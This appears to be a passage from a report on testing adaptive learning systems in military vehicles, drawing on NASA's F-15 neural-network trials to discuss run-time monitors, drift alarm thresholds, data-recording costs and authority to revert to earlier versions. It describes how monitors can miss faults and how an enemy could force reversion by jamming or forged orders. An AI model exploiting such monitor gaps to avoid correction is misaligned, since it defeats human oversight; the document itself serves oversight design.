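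NASA's engineers recorded the parameters of the F-15's networks in flight and put them into a computer model of the aircraft. When they set one pitch parameter to zero in the model, the odd response in roll disappeared. They also found a roll parameter that could have corrected the problem but had hardly changed. The three networks had only 23 parameters between them, so this approach would be far harder for a network with millions.

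The Department of Defense lists the costs of both methods but does not estimate them in money or time:

| Run-time assurance | Recording internal decisions |
|---|---|
| The system's design and software become more complex | Testing becomes more complex and needs special tools and skills |
| Processing data in real time takes computing power and may slow the system | The volume of data may overwhelm the testers |
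| It is hard to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time | The records may not explain an AI component's behaviour, so testers may need other tools |
| Observing a running system usually slows it somewhat | Designing and building the recording tools can be expensive |
| The monitor itself needs verification | |

The amount of data can be a serious problem in the field. A vehicle that records one megabyte a second for ten hours produces 36 gigabytes a day. A radio link that carries 100 kilobytes a second would take 100 hours to send one day's record. The vehicle could store everything until it returns to base and transmit only short summaries, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the summaries should include. An enemy who captures the vehicle may also get the records, which could show in detail how it makes decisions.

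### When a drift alarm should sound

A run-time monitor acts on a clear danger within a fraction of a second, while a drift alarm checks for a gradual decline over many trips. The Pentagon's testing manual calls for "timely" detection of drift, but a faster alarm usually gives more false alarms.

Suppose each of 200 vehicles learns separately and makes ten trips a day. A healthy vehicle gets stuck on 2 per cent of its trips. A computer checks each vehicle's record after every 100 trips, which is every ten days. One vehicle learns a bad habit just after a check and from then on gets stuck on 6 per cent of its trips.

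| Alarm sounds if a vehicle gets stuck at least | False alarms in the fleet every ten days | Chance of catching the bad vehicle at each check | Average time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 72% | 14 days |
| 6 times | 3 | 56% | 18 days |
| 8 times | 0.2 | 25% | 40 days |

At the most sensitive setting, staff would investigate about one healthy vehicle a day and might start to ignore the alarm. At the least sensitive setting, the bad vehicle would make about 400 trips before anyone knew. Some learning systems in recent experiments lost most of a skill much faster than that.

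If all 200 vehicles ran the same version, staff could combine their records. The fleet makes 2,000 trips a day, so the number of stuck vehicles would rise from about 40 a day to about 120, and staff would notice on the first day. Staff lose this advantage when each vehicle learns separately.

The alarm also has to measure the right thing. A vehicle that avoids brown ground may get stuck less often than before, so this alarm would never sound. An alarm for changes in route choice would detect the habit, but it would also sound whenever a vehicle learned a better way through a forest. Such an alarm is a good reason to examine a vehicle, but not to reset it automatically.

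In the F-15 trials, a reasonable threshold missed a real problem. To stop the networks from reacting to every small error, engineers had them ignore errors up to 120 per cent of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated flying. During the rolling oscillation, the roll errors stayed below this threshold, so the roll network did not respond. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the threshold should be lower, but not so low that the system becomes too sensitive. Engineers found this balance difficult even with a small network and a fully instrumented aircraft.

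### Who may order a return to an earlier version

Once someone confirms that a system has become worse, the usual remedy is to restore an earlier version. NASA made reverting much easier than turning the learning on. The crew had to operate up to 14 switches and buttons to start the networks with a simulated failure, and the control room approved and checked each selection. The pilot could stop the networks in three ways, and the floating limiter could also disengage them automatically.

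The same principle would suit a fleet. An onboard monitor could disconnect the learned behaviour immediately in physical danger, and a crew could revert its own vehicle without asking anyone. Restoring the learned version would require a tester's approval. Reverting all 200 vehicles may remove a skill that other crews are relying on at that moment, so one named officer should have that authority, with advice from testers and commanders. The developer should not decide alone, because it may be reluctant to admit a fault.

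Reverting can be dangerous. NASA's pilots flew further apart than usual in formation, in case the system disengaged and the aircraft moved suddenly. The team also ruled out larger simulated failures because the change back to the normal controls could have been too violent. A driverless vehicle should likewise slow down or stop before it changes versions, if the situation allows. If the vehicle stores notes about its surroundings, engineers need to restore the notes that belong with the earlier version, or the old model may use notes made by the new one.

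Sometimes the earlier version can no longer do the job. If the F-15's tail were damaged in combat, turning off its networks would leave the pilot with a controller designed for an intact aircraft, which might be worse than an imperfect learned one. Testers should therefore check the earlier version under the conditions that led the system to adapt, as well as in normal use.

An order to revert also has to reach the vehicles. Sofia and colleagues want defence engineers to plan for networks that are "denied, disrupted, intermittent, and limited". If 100 vehicles with a faulty version are out of contact for three days, and each drives ten hours a day and fails an average of once every 500 hours, they will have about six failures before the order arrives. Each vehicle should therefore carry a copy of an approved earlier version and a rule for what to do when it is out of contact.

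The rule could make the vehicle revert after, for example, 24 hours without radio contact, but then an enemy could force it back to an older and perhaps weaker version by jamming its radio. If the vehicle kept learning instead, nobody could check the changes. A reasonable compromise is to freeze learning after 24 hours and keep the current version unless the onboard monitor or the crew finds a problem. The vehicle also needs to verify that an order to revert is genuine, since an enemy could otherwise forge one and force it back without jamming.
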